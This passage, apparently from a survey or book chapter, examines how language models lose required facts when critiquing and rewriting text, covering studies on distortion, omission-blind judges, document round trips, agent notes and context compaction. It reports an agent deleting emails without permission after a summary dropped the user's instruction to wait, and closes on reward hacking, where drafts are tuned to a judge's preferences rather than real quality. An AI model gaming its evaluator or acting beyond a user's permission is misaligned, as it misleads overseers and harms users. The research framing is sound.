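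xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, gave revisions based on short feedback an average of 83.30 and those based on detailed feedback 80.67. Short feedback did better for every model in every direction. But the original translations averaged 83.46, so short feedback mainly avoided damage and did not improve them. That average covers a larger set of translations, which makes the small difference between 83.30 and 83.46 hard to interpret. In a separate test on 2,700 examples, asking for a second version with no feedback raised the score by 0.39 points.

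The comments in this study were only another model's opinion, unlike a test result or the word counts in the length task. The evaluator had no correct translation to compare with, and some of its complaints may have been wrong. Revision with the unshortened comments lowered the average to 82.13, and to 81.40 when the evaluator and translator were the same model. The effect ranged from a gain of 3.29 points for German-to-Chinese, where the first translations were weak, to a loss of 5.01 points for English-to-Spanish, where they were much stronger.

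The size of the difference between short and detailed feedback is less certain than its direction. Rewriting a comment while staying close to its wording lowered the score by 1.87 points, so rewriting may itself do harm. When the evaluators wrote short or detailed comments directly, short comments scored 1.15 points higher instead of 2.63, although this test used a different mix of models and languages. Short feedback also scored better on a second automatic measure, but no human judges compared the translations.

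Liu and colleagues suggest that extra detail may give the model too many things to change, or that short comments may look more like the instructions it learned to follow in training. They did not test either explanation. Their shortened comments sometimes left out quoted phrases or numbers that supported the criticism. A translator could still find those details in the source sentence, but in tasks where a correct figure appears only in the critique, shortening the critique could remove information the model needs to correct its output.

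## How a rewrite drops what the task required

A revision can improve everything the critique mentions and still leave the output useless because it drops something the task required. Usually, the critique covers a few qualities, such as tone, clarity or length, and leaves out required details that were already correct, such as an order number or address. The model then rewrites the whole text, so these details remain only if the model copies them. If the new draft still makes sense without the order number, the critic may not flag the omission. The loop stops when the critic finds nothing more to fix, and returns the incomplete draft.

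A self-refinement loop is most likely to drop a task requirement when each round produces a complete new text. A coding agent that replaces a few lines of a file avoids much of this risk because it leaves the other lines unchanged.

### A refund message in three rounds

The following example is invented. An online shop needs to tell a customer, Ms Okafor, how to return a faulty heater. The message must contain the order number, the refund amount, the deadline and the return address. On 5 March a model drafts it from the shop's records, and a critic with instructions to make messages warm and brief reviews it. After the first draft, both the critic and the rewriting model see only the latest version. The first draft is complete but curt:

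> Ms Okafor: Return the faulty heater from order 70316 by 14 March to Unit 6, 40 Mill Road, Norwich. Write the order number on the parcel. We will then refund £84.50.

The critic comments that this sounds like a command, and suggests apologising for the fault and thanking the customer. The first rewrite does both:

> Dear Ms Okafor, we're so sorry that your heater arrived faulty, and thank you for letting us know. Please send it to Unit 6, 40 Mill Road, Norwich, by 14 March, and we'll refund your £84.50.

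The second critique is that the tone is much better, but the message is long for a phone screen and its last sentence is crowded.

> Dear Ms Okafor, we're so sorry about your heater! Please send it to our Norwich returns centre in the next two weeks, and we'll refund your £84.50.

The third critique is that the time limit adds pressure and the ending sounds like a business transaction.

> Dear Ms Okafor, we're so sorry about your heater! Just send it back when you get a chance, and we'll take care of your refund.

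The critic judges this version warm and brief, and the loop stops.

| Required item | First draft | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | 70316 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Refund amount | £84.50 | £84.50 | £84.50 | "your refund" |
| Deadline | 14 March | 14 March | "in the next two weeks" | "when you get a chance" |
| Return address | Full address | Full address | "our Norwich returns centre" | Missing |
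| Items intact | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Each critique was reasonable. Customers expect an apology for a faulty product, and long messages are hard to read on a phone. But Ms Okafor cannot act on the last message. She doesn't know where to send the heater, and she may send it after the deadline. If she finds the address herself, the warehouse will have no order number to match to her parcel.

The last message could have kept these details and still been warm and brief: "Dear Ms Okafor, we're so sorry about your heater! Please send it to Unit 6, 40 Mill Road, Norwich, by 14 March, marked 'order 70316', and we'll refund your £84.50." This version is only five words longer. If the rewriting prompt had included the earlier drafts, as it does in Self-Refine, the model could have restored the missing details, but none of the critiques would have prompted it to.

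### Removal, distortion and blurring

A rewrite can lose a requirement in three ways. Removal deletes the required item, as happened to the order number. Distortion keeps the item but changes its meaning. The second rewrite did this to the deadline, moving it back by five days, because two weeks from 5 March is 19 March. Blurring makes the item less specific, as when a full address becomes "our Norwich returns centre" or a person's name becomes "the customer".

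Each form needs a different check. A program that searches the text for "70316" will detect its removal, but this kind of search can miss a distortion. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) gives an example in which an editing model changes a mineral sample's water content from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". The number is still there, but a true value of 1.49 fits the first statement and contradicts the second. Blurring can also pass a fact-check, because the vaguer statement is usually still true.

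Rewriting often distorts a text, even without a critique. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings. Another model judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. The level of certainty changed in 37.5% to 64.0% of the paraphrases, depending on the model. For sentences from chest X-ray reports, the range was 24.3% to 38.3%. One report listed a chronic lung disease among several possible explanations for a finding, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

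Asking for a particular style made distortion more common. When asked to put a scientific finding in the style of a newspaper report, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the finding's certainty in 74.8% of cases, up from 48.1% for plain paraphrases. Human-written news versions of the same findings changed it in 23.9% of cases, although their writers may have had more context. Human annotators agreed only weakly about certainty, so some of the changes must be slight.

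### Errors, losses and trade-offs

Requirement loss differs from a reasoning error, in which the model fails to work out the right answer or abandons it for a wrong one. The refund message already contained the correct order number, and keeping it took no reasoning. Requirement loss also differs from overcorrection, in which the model follows a bad comment. An example would be the critic wrongly commenting that the refund should be £48.50 and the model changing the amount. In the refund loop, the critic objected to the pressure of a time limit but never called any of the lost items incorrect.

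When a writer leaves out a detail on purpose, the result can look the same as a requirement loss. Someone who asks for a fifty-word summary of a long report accepts that most of the details will go, and the shop might leave out the address because a printed label comes with every heater. In both cases, someone who knows what the text is for has decided that it can do without the detail. Whether a missing detail counts as a requirement loss depends on that purpose, so researchers can count such losses only if they record the requirements before the revision starts.

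### What changes when a model rewrites

How much of a text changes depends partly on how much the model revises at once. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had nine models translate literary texts in seven language pairs and revise the translations up to four times. When the models revised one segment at a time, usually a sentence, they typically changed 25% to 40% of the words. When they rewrote about 2,000 words at once, five of the nine changed less than 5%. So a model can regenerate a long text and copy nearly all of it. But the versions with few changes also tended to improve less, and less reliably.

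Professional translators scored translations by four of these models before and after revision. The table gives the change in score when the model was simply asked to improve the translation, and when it listed the errors before revising.

| Model | Accuracy, plain request | Fluency, plain request | Style and terms, plain request | Accuracy, critique first | Fluency, critique first | Style and terms, critique first |
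|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 | +4.4 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 | −1.5 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +5.0 |

Fluency and style improved for every model, but accuracy fell for three of the four. GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, probably because its first translations were much less accurate than the other models' and left more to fix. Writing a critique first reduced the accuracy losses but did not eliminate them. The overall score rose for all four models with both methods, so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed the losses.

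The losses were small, and a second test was more favourable to revision. Translators compared 102 passages by DeepSeek-V3 before and after revision, without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the revised version 97.5% of the time for fluency and 76.1% for accuracy. They preferred it for accuracy in 37 of 40 Spanish passages but only 14 of 27 German ones.

Both the instructions and the material in the prompt affected accuracy. When DeepSeek-V3 revised without the source text, its accuracy score from an automatic judge fell by 3.8 points, despite an instruction not to change the meaning. The score fell by 0.2 points with the source text, and rose by 1.0 with an instruction to look for accuracy errors.

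Tan and colleagues conclude that revision moves a text towards what the revising model would have written. When the weaker Qwen2.5-14B revised DeepSeek-V3's translations, the score fell from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round. When DeepSeek-V3 revised Qwen2.5-14B's translations, the score rose from 64.8 to 83.1. DeepSeek-V3's confidence in a word of the first translation barely predicted whether it would later change that word, so its edits were not focused on doubtful passages. After segment-by-segment revision, the model assigned its text a higher probability as writing in the target language but a lower probability as a translation of the source.

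Tao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when models revised their estimates of film ratings. The models' second answers drifted towards their usual predictions, while people's revisions stayed close to their first answers. If rewriting generally has this effect, identifiers such as the number 70316 are at particular risk, because a model can produce a typical apology from its usual patterns but not a specific number.

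People also change less than language models do when they revise prose. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and then revised using experts' comments. Three models revised the same first drafts using the same comments. The models' versions moved further from the originals in meaning than the students' did, according to an automatic measure, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

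One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reversed the comparison, but the new version still concluded that America was not ready. The experts' comments covered content as well as grammar, which may have encouraged the models to go beyond their instructions.

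### Improving one quality at the expense of another

*ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested how feedback on one quality of a summary affects its other qualities. The qualities were faithfulness (agreement with the source), completeness (the share of key facts included) and conciseness. Llama-3.1-8B produced feedback by checking each summary sentence by sentence and fact by fact, then revised the summary using feedback on one quality or on all three. GPT-4o scored the revised summaries for all three qualities.

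| Feedback | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| All three at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 |

Feedback on conciseness made the summaries more concise but less complete. Faithfulness also fell, but that drop could be due to chance. Feedback on completeness improved all three qualities. Two earlier methods that check only faithfulness, DCR and ACUEval, lowered completeness by 3.6 and 2.6 points. Yun and colleagues suggest this can happen when a model deletes a whole sentence to fix a small factual error and loses the key fact in that sentence.

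They also trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to consider whether acting on one comment would harm another quality. The model scored 82.7 for faithfulness, 60.0 for completeness and 83.4 for conciseness. Some of the completeness lost with the other methods may be a legitimate trade-off, because a shorter summary has room for fewer facts. The scores do not show which of the lost facts a reader needed.

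A loop that looks for gaps can cause the opposite problem by adding irrelevant material. In *GIER* (2025), a model looked for shortcomings in its own answers and revised them over five rounds. On questions about privacy policies, it found more of the relevant sentences in every round, but a growing share of the sentences it selected were irrelevant.

### Rewriting the instructions

The text being rewritten can be a set of requirements. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) used a critique-and-rewrite loop to improve the instructions in a training dataset. GPT-4o scored and commented on each instruction for seven qualities, including clarity and conciseness, then used the comments to rewrite it. Human annotators compared 60 of the rewritten instructions with the originals. They judged that 66.7% kept the same intent, 21.7% had a different constraint or output format, and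 8.3% had become a different task. They reached no majority on the rest.

For example, one original instruction was to write a sentence using five synonyms, and the new version specified synonyms for "happy". This made a vague instruction easier to follow but added a requirement the original writer had not set. Lee and colleagues count 88.4% of the rewritten instructions as preserving the core task, including those with a changed format. A changed format can make the task fail if another program has to read the output.

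Training on the rewritten instructions improved most benchmark results, but it sometimes hurt tasks with a strict output format. One task was to list the people, organisations and locations in a news article as JSON. The model trained on the original instructions returned only the JSON and scored 9. The model trained on the rewritten ones scored 5, because it first printed a long list that included "skilled workforce" and "electric vehicles", and then classed a planned factory as a location. This is indirect evidence that rewrites drop requirements, since the second model added unwanted content and no rewrite had removed the request for JSON. He's experiments offer a closer case, because the small model that rewrote its own standing instructions often changed the rule about the answer line and then broke answers that had been right.

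### Why the next critique misses the gap

A missing fact leaves nothing on the page to question, unlike an added or altered one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how much this matters for models that check clinical notes. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, which was a missing fact from the consultation in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. Judge models read the consultation transcript and scored both notes.

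Across eight judge setups, the judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, and in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. When the judges saw one note at a time, as a critic in a loop would, they did not reliably flag notes with omissions more often than complete ones. In an earlier study with planted errors, doctors caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

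Finding an omission in a consultation note is harder than spotting a missing address in a short message, because a consultation produces dozens of facts and a good note can leave some of them out. But models also struggle when they can compare two versions directly. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy. They scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding inserted text, and on average 56.9% lower at finding deleted text. Deletions were harder to find when there were fewer of them, which suggests that a single number dropped in a refinement loop would be hard to catch. One proposed explanation is that a model's attention mechanism works on text that is present, and a deletion leaves nothing to attend to. Placeholders marking the gaps made the task much easier, which supports this.

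A smooth rewrite can also make a distortion easier to miss. In a November 2026 audit, Kaliutau planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as turning "some" into "all". One version of each passage contained only that change. In the other, a model also reworded the surrounding sentences but kept the altered sentence word for word. Four judge models compared each version with the original and decided whether it preserved the meaning. The table shows how often they wrongly approved each version.

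| Judge | Change alone | Change within a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 |

For passages with a verdict on both versions, rewriting raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points. Three of the four comparisons had more missing verdicts than planned, but the rate would still have risen whatever those verdicts had been. In one passage, the claim that people "often" mistake familiarity for understanding became a claim that they "always" do. DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected this change when it appeared by itself but approved the passage when the change was part of the rewrite. Its explanation for the approval mentioned the change and called it minor.

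Because Kaliutau planted the changes, the audit measures how well models check a rewrite, not how often rewriting distorts a text. However, a reviewer who examined a sample of 24 rewrites found possible changes of meaning beyond the planted ones in 20, even though the rewriting model was told to keep every claim and qualification. This is only a hint of how often distortion occurs, because the sample is small, only one reviewer examined it, and the model had to reword nearly every sentence, which most critiques would not require.

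A critic may also miss an item because it doesn't know that the task requires it. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of feedback on tasks that require specialist knowledge, each with a list of grading criteria. When the critic could not see the criteria, its critiques helped fix 36.8% of the failed criteria, compared with 36.5% when the model started again with no critique. When the critic could see them, 73.8% were fixed.

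### The chance that every item survives

Even a small risk to each item adds up when a text has many of them. Suppose that each of n required items survives a rewrite with probability s. If the losses are independent and the model never restores a lost item, the probability that all n items survive k rewrites is

sⁿᵏ

With ten items, a 99% chance of keeping each one and four rewrites, the probability of keeping all ten is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. About one output in three would lack at least one required item. This would be hard to see in an average, since the mean output would still contain 9.6 of the ten items. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the chance of keeping each item.

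| Chance of keeping each item in one rewrite | All ten survive one rewrite | All ten survive four rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% |

For a 95% chance that all ten items survive four rewrites, the model could lose an item only about once in 780 opportunities.

These rates are illustrations, and the independence assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, because a rewrite that cuts a sentence removes every item in it. If all ten items always survived or disappeared together, the chance of keeping them through four rewrites would be 0.99⁴, or 96%. The risk may also fall after the first rewrite, because the most vulnerable items are lost first. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase scientific sentences repeatedly, most of the changes in certainty came in the first rewrite. In X-ray reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences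 more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. A constant 20% risk in each rewrite would have produced 67% after five.

### Direct measurements

None of these studies counts how many names, dates or identifiers disappear when a model rewrites a text in response to its own critique. Two results come close. Huang and colleagues found that keyword coverage fell when they ran Self-Refine on well-prompted drafts. Yun and colleagues found that revising summaries once for conciseness lowered the share of key facts they included from 46.4% to 44.2%, a loss of about one in twenty of the facts originally included. Both are net changes, so if the rewrites also added items, they dropped more than these results show. The keyword test used a 2023 version of ChatGPT and the summary test used a small open model, so current models may lose less.

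Rewrites can also drop requirements when the feedback comes from outside the model. Yen and colleagues used another model to label 842 revisions, covering programming, complex instructions and specialist questions. It labelled 44% of them as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. Many of the revisions that addressed all of the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This was most common on the complex instructions and specialist questions, where an answer has to meet several criteria at once.

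Coding agents have the same problem when a user keeps adding requirements. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 11.4% of previously working requirements failed a later check. After 20.9% of successful repairs, another stated requirement was still unmet, either because the agent had never finished it or because a later edit had broken it. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) describes one such case, in which four agents built a messaging app with 56 requirements. In the third round, the function for deleting chat history partly stopped working while the agents were fixing other features. The researchers noticed this because they rescored the requirements after every round, whereas the critic in the refund loop checked only warmth and length.

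## Losses that build up over repeated rewriting

Agents often rewrite the same text many times. A user may ask for one change after another to a set of accounts, or an agent may keep revising its own notes on how to do its job. When each rewrite starts from the latest version, a fact dropped in one rewrite stays missing unless the agent can find it somewhere else.

### Edits that should cancel out

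In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage in documents. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, programming, crystallography, cooking and music notation. It uses real documents from the web, most of them a few pages long.

Checking an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its inverse. In one pair, the model splits the accounts of a non-profit organisation into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original accounts. If s is the original document, σ is the edit and σ⁻¹ is its inverse, the result is

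ŝ = σ⁻¹(σ(s))

and a program scores how closely ŝ matches s. Each instruction goes to a fresh session that contains the current files but not the original, so the model cannot look up what an earlier edit lost. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

The score depends on content, not wording. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not.

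These edits follow a user's instructions, with no critic involved, so the test isolates the rewriting step of a self-critique loop from the effects of bad critiques. They are also harder than a typical request to improve a text because the model has to reorganise or convert the whole document, so a loop that only adjusts tone may lose less.

### Results after 20 edits

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table gives scores for six of them, where 100 means that the document came back intact.

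| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |

The three best models lost an average of 25% by the end, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. A short test would have been misleading, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

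The losses slowed over time. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing 5.7% of the remaining content in every round trip, it would have finished at about 56%. The most vulnerable details may disappear first, as in the repeated paraphrases of X-ray reports. But the losses continued, and GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7% after 100 edits. Longer documents also lost more. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

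Python code was the main exception. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98%, the level Laban and colleagues consider good enough for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models may do better on Python because developers can train them on code by running it and rewarding the versions that work, whereas few other fields have such a convenient check.

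Newer models probably lose less. The final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which is 16 months newer. In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and pointed out that real systems can check a document between edits. The test measures only whether the content survived, not whether each edit did what the user wanted.

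### Large errors and distorted details

Most of the 25% average loss came from a few large failures rather than gradual damage to every document. Round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had such a failure in 38% of its 20-edit runs and GPT-5.4 in 55%, which left many documents without serious damage. Losses therefore come in clusters, unlike the small independent risks in the survival calculation. A user who checks the first few edits and finds no problems could still receive a badly damaged document later.

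Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly distorted it. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting the parts of each document, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after a round trip. They attributed any fall in the count to deletion and the rest of the loss to distortion. This division is rough because a model that drops one ingredient and invents another leaves the count unchanged.

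The change affects how the output can be checked. Counting the entries in a set of accounts will reveal a missing payment but not a payment with the wrong amount. Asking another model to compare the documents may not help much either, since GPT-5.4's similarity scores for two versions agreed only moderately with those of the specialised programs.

### Why a basic set of tools did not help

Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, so that they could change part of a file without rewriting the rest. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by an average of six points after 20 edits. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with the tools and 71.5% without them.

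The models often did not use the tools in ways that would have protected the document. GPT-4.1 relied on code alone for 10% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 for 45%. In most of the rest, the models wrote out files themselves, which carries the same risk as rewriting without tools. With tools, they also read two to five times as much text. Laban and colleagues had left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where running code would have helped most.

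The result is therefore weak evidence about better tools. In *DocOps* (2026), another test of document editing, agents did far better when they could write their own code and inspect the resulting files than when they had to choose from a fixed set of operations. *DocOps* did not test models without tools, so it does not contradict DELEGATE-52.

### Notes that shrink

Repeated rewriting can cause similar losses in an agent's notes. *Reflexion* kept only a few reflections at a time, but later systems build up a larger store of lessons and put it in the prompt for each new task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways rewriting can ruin such a store.

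They call the first brevity bias, a tendency for repeated revision to produce short, general instructions. In their example, from *The Prompt Alchemist* (2025), a system repeatedly revised prompts for writing software tests and kept producing nearly identical instructions, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". These instructions are sound but give a model no new information, and they leave out details that would have helped, such as a common mistake in one kind of program.

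The second problem, context collapse, is more sudden. Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that has the model rewrite its whole store of lessons after every task. The tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps, such as email and payments. After 60 steps, the store had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%.

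With no notes, the agent scored 63.7%. Losing the lessons explains why the benefit disappeared, but not why the agent did worse than it did without notes. The few remaining lines may have been misleading, or part of the difference may be chance. This is a single case, so it shows how severe a collapse can be but not how often one occurs.

### Instructions that disappear from summaries

Agents also rewrite the record of their conversation with the user. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the program running the agent replaces it with a summary, a step developers call compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how compaction affects "side constraints", which are instructions about how to do a task that the agent could ignore and still finish the task.

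In one experiment, a user asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and added, "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when the user told it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. The summary kept the goal of clearing out the inbox, so the agent had no reason to stop and ask.

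Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In some summaries, the request for suggestions had become a plan to delete emails, and repeating the instruction may not fully undo that.

Wang and colleagues planted side constraints in long conversations and research records. Summaries of these texts kept an average of 17% of the constraints. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real requests to fix software, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

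*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports much smaller losses. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of 269 user constraints. More than a third of the constraints described features of the software, and the summaries kept 94% of those. They dropped 36% of the instructions about how the agent should work, which are closer to side constraints. The two studies also used different models and conversations, and Wang and colleagues put many of their constraints in long stretches of unrelated text. Both results still fit the pattern in the refund message.

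### Keeping entries separate

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system called ACE to prevent context collapse. It stores lessons as a list of separate entries, each with an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counts of how often the agent has found it helpful or harmful.

The model has three roles. As the generator, it attempts a task using the list and marks the entries that helped or misled it. As the reflector, it draws lessons from the attempt. As the curator, it turns those lessons into a few new entries. An ordinary program then adds the entries to the list, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates. The model never has to reproduce the whole list, so it cannot lose an old lesson by leaving it out of a new copy.

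On AppWorld, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the reflector had the correct answers, and to 57.2% when it had only the results of running the agent's code. ACE scored 59.5% and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9% when each system updated its notes during the test.

The systems in those comparisons differ in several ways. A more direct test changed only how ACE updated its store of notes. On AppWorld's standard tasks, the agent averaged 53.3% without notes, 56.9% when the model rewrote them in full, and 70.3% when they were kept as separate entries. Most of the gain therefore depended on how the notes were updated.

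Storing advice in separate entries preserves bad advice as well as good. In a financial labelling task with no correct answers to learn from, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues made the reflector give harmful advice at every step, accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 78.3% when the reflector worked normally and had access to correct answers. Harmful advice at every tenth step did little damage.

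Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that ACE and six other memory systems each declined from its best score in at least one setting. To find out which part of an update causes the decline, they had GPT-5.4 keep notes on a stream of visual puzzles, each with a hidden rule. They then restricted how it could change the notes.

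| Permitted change | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewriting existing entries | 43.2 |
| Adding entries only | 50.0 |
| Adding and deleting entries | 64.0 |
| Adding entries without access to earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Keeping the full records, with no summaries | 76.6 |

Preventing rewrites while still allowing deletions raised accuracy by about 21 points. Hiding earlier entries from a model that could only add new ones also made a difference of 20 points. A mistake in an old entry can apparently spread to new ones even if the model never edits it. Full records did best because every summary leaves something out, but they eventually become too long for the context window.

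Accuracy depended on the number of rewrites as well as the material. On 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without notes in at least one of ten runs, its average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass of note-taking and 38.5% after ten. The notes came from correct solutions to the puzzles, so bad evidence cannot explain the decline. In a smaller test with 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 still solved all of them when it had summarised all the solutions together, but only about 54% when it had updated its notes after each puzzle.

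Newer models had the same problem when they could manage their notes freely. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, reached 80% with them, and then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to 58% with them, then fell to 48%, so its notes still helped at the end. Measuring a fall from the highest score exaggerates it somewhat, because the highest score is partly due to chance. This exaggeration does not explain why GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both finished 10 points below their scores without notes.

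### An audit that found little damage

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *CHASE*. They simulated web page owners repeatedly rewriting their pages to rank higher in an AI search system. In each of 20 rounds, one model ranked the pages, and a program identified the features that set the top pages apart, such as their length or number of headings. GPT-5.4-mini then rewrote some of the lower-ranked pages to match those features.

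Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited 3,472 of these rewrites and passed 93.0% of them. It found invented facts in 3.4%, missing citations in 2.3% and missing quotations in 2.1%. The pass rate did not fall over time, going from 90.3% in the earliest round checked to 96.4% in round 15. Gao and colleagues concluded that accumulating damage was unlikely to explain the other changes they saw in the pages.

The audit does not rule out accumulating damage because it compared each rewrite only with the version before it. If an early rewrite removes a citation, later rewrites cannot lose it again and can all pass, so early losses could even raise the pass rate. DELEGATE-52 compares every version with the original, so a loss continues to count.

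A 93% pass rate for each rewrite can also leave many pages damaged by the end. A page outside the top tenth had about a 29% chance of being rewritten in each round, or about six rewrites on average over 20 rounds. If 7% of rewrites fail and the failures are independent, about a third of such pages would have at least one failure. The single-step failure rate was similar in DELEGATE-52, where 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a large failure in the first round trip.

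The audit also defined damage more narrowly. It checked only for invented facts, missing citations and missing quotations, so a rewrite could drop a price or a date and still pass. A model did the checking, and models often miss omissions and changes of meaning in a fluent rewrite.

Gao and colleagues also made losses less likely. They told the model to preserve every factual claim and keep roughly the same length, and a program rejected any rewrite less than half or more than 1.5 times the length of the previous version. That filter would have stopped the collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122. The audit covered only rewrites that passed the filter. The task was easier too, because adding headings or shortening sentences requires less reorganisation than splitting a set of accounts and merging it again.

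Conflicting instructions may have caused the damage that the audit did find. The model sometimes had to add references, expert quotations or recent dates to match the top pages, but another instruction prohibited inventing any. When a page lacked that material, the model could follow one instruction only by breaking the other.

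## When the critic's score rises and quality does not

In *CHASE*, the rewriting model moved web pages towards whatever features the top-ranked pages had. A self-critique loop similarly moves its drafts towards whatever its evaluator scores highly. Because the evaluator only approximates the goal, its scores can rise while quality stalls or falls.

To see how, split the score of a draft y into its true quality, q, and the evaluator's error, e:

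score(y) = q(y) + e(y)

A loop that keeps every higher-scoring rewrite will keep those that improve the output, but also those that only make the critic overrate it more. The first rounds usually fix real faults. Once those are gone, more of the remaining ways to raise the score rely on the critic's error. Overrating every draft by the same amount does little harm. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the evaluator still ranks outputs correctly, although it could make a loop with a fixed passing score stop too early.

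When one model both writes and evaluates, its mistakes in the two roles are likely to match. If it mistakes ornate wording for vivid description, it will add ornate wording when it writes and reward it when it evaluates.

### Reward hacking in training and in context

Researchers first studied this problem in training, where they call it reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) were the first to define it formally, as poor performance on the true reward caused by optimising an imperfect substitute for it. They also showed that it is very hard to construct a substitute that can never cause this problem. Training changes the model's weights, so an exploit learned in training can affect every later answer.

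During in-context reward hacking, the evaluator's score rises over several rounds while true quality stalls or falls. The model's weights stay the same, and only the drafts, critiques and scores in the prompt change. The damage normally stays in one output, but it can spread if the system saves the text. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt used the judge model's preferred vocabulary. The judge then passed 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the defects the system flagged were no more likely to be real.

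### The essay experiment

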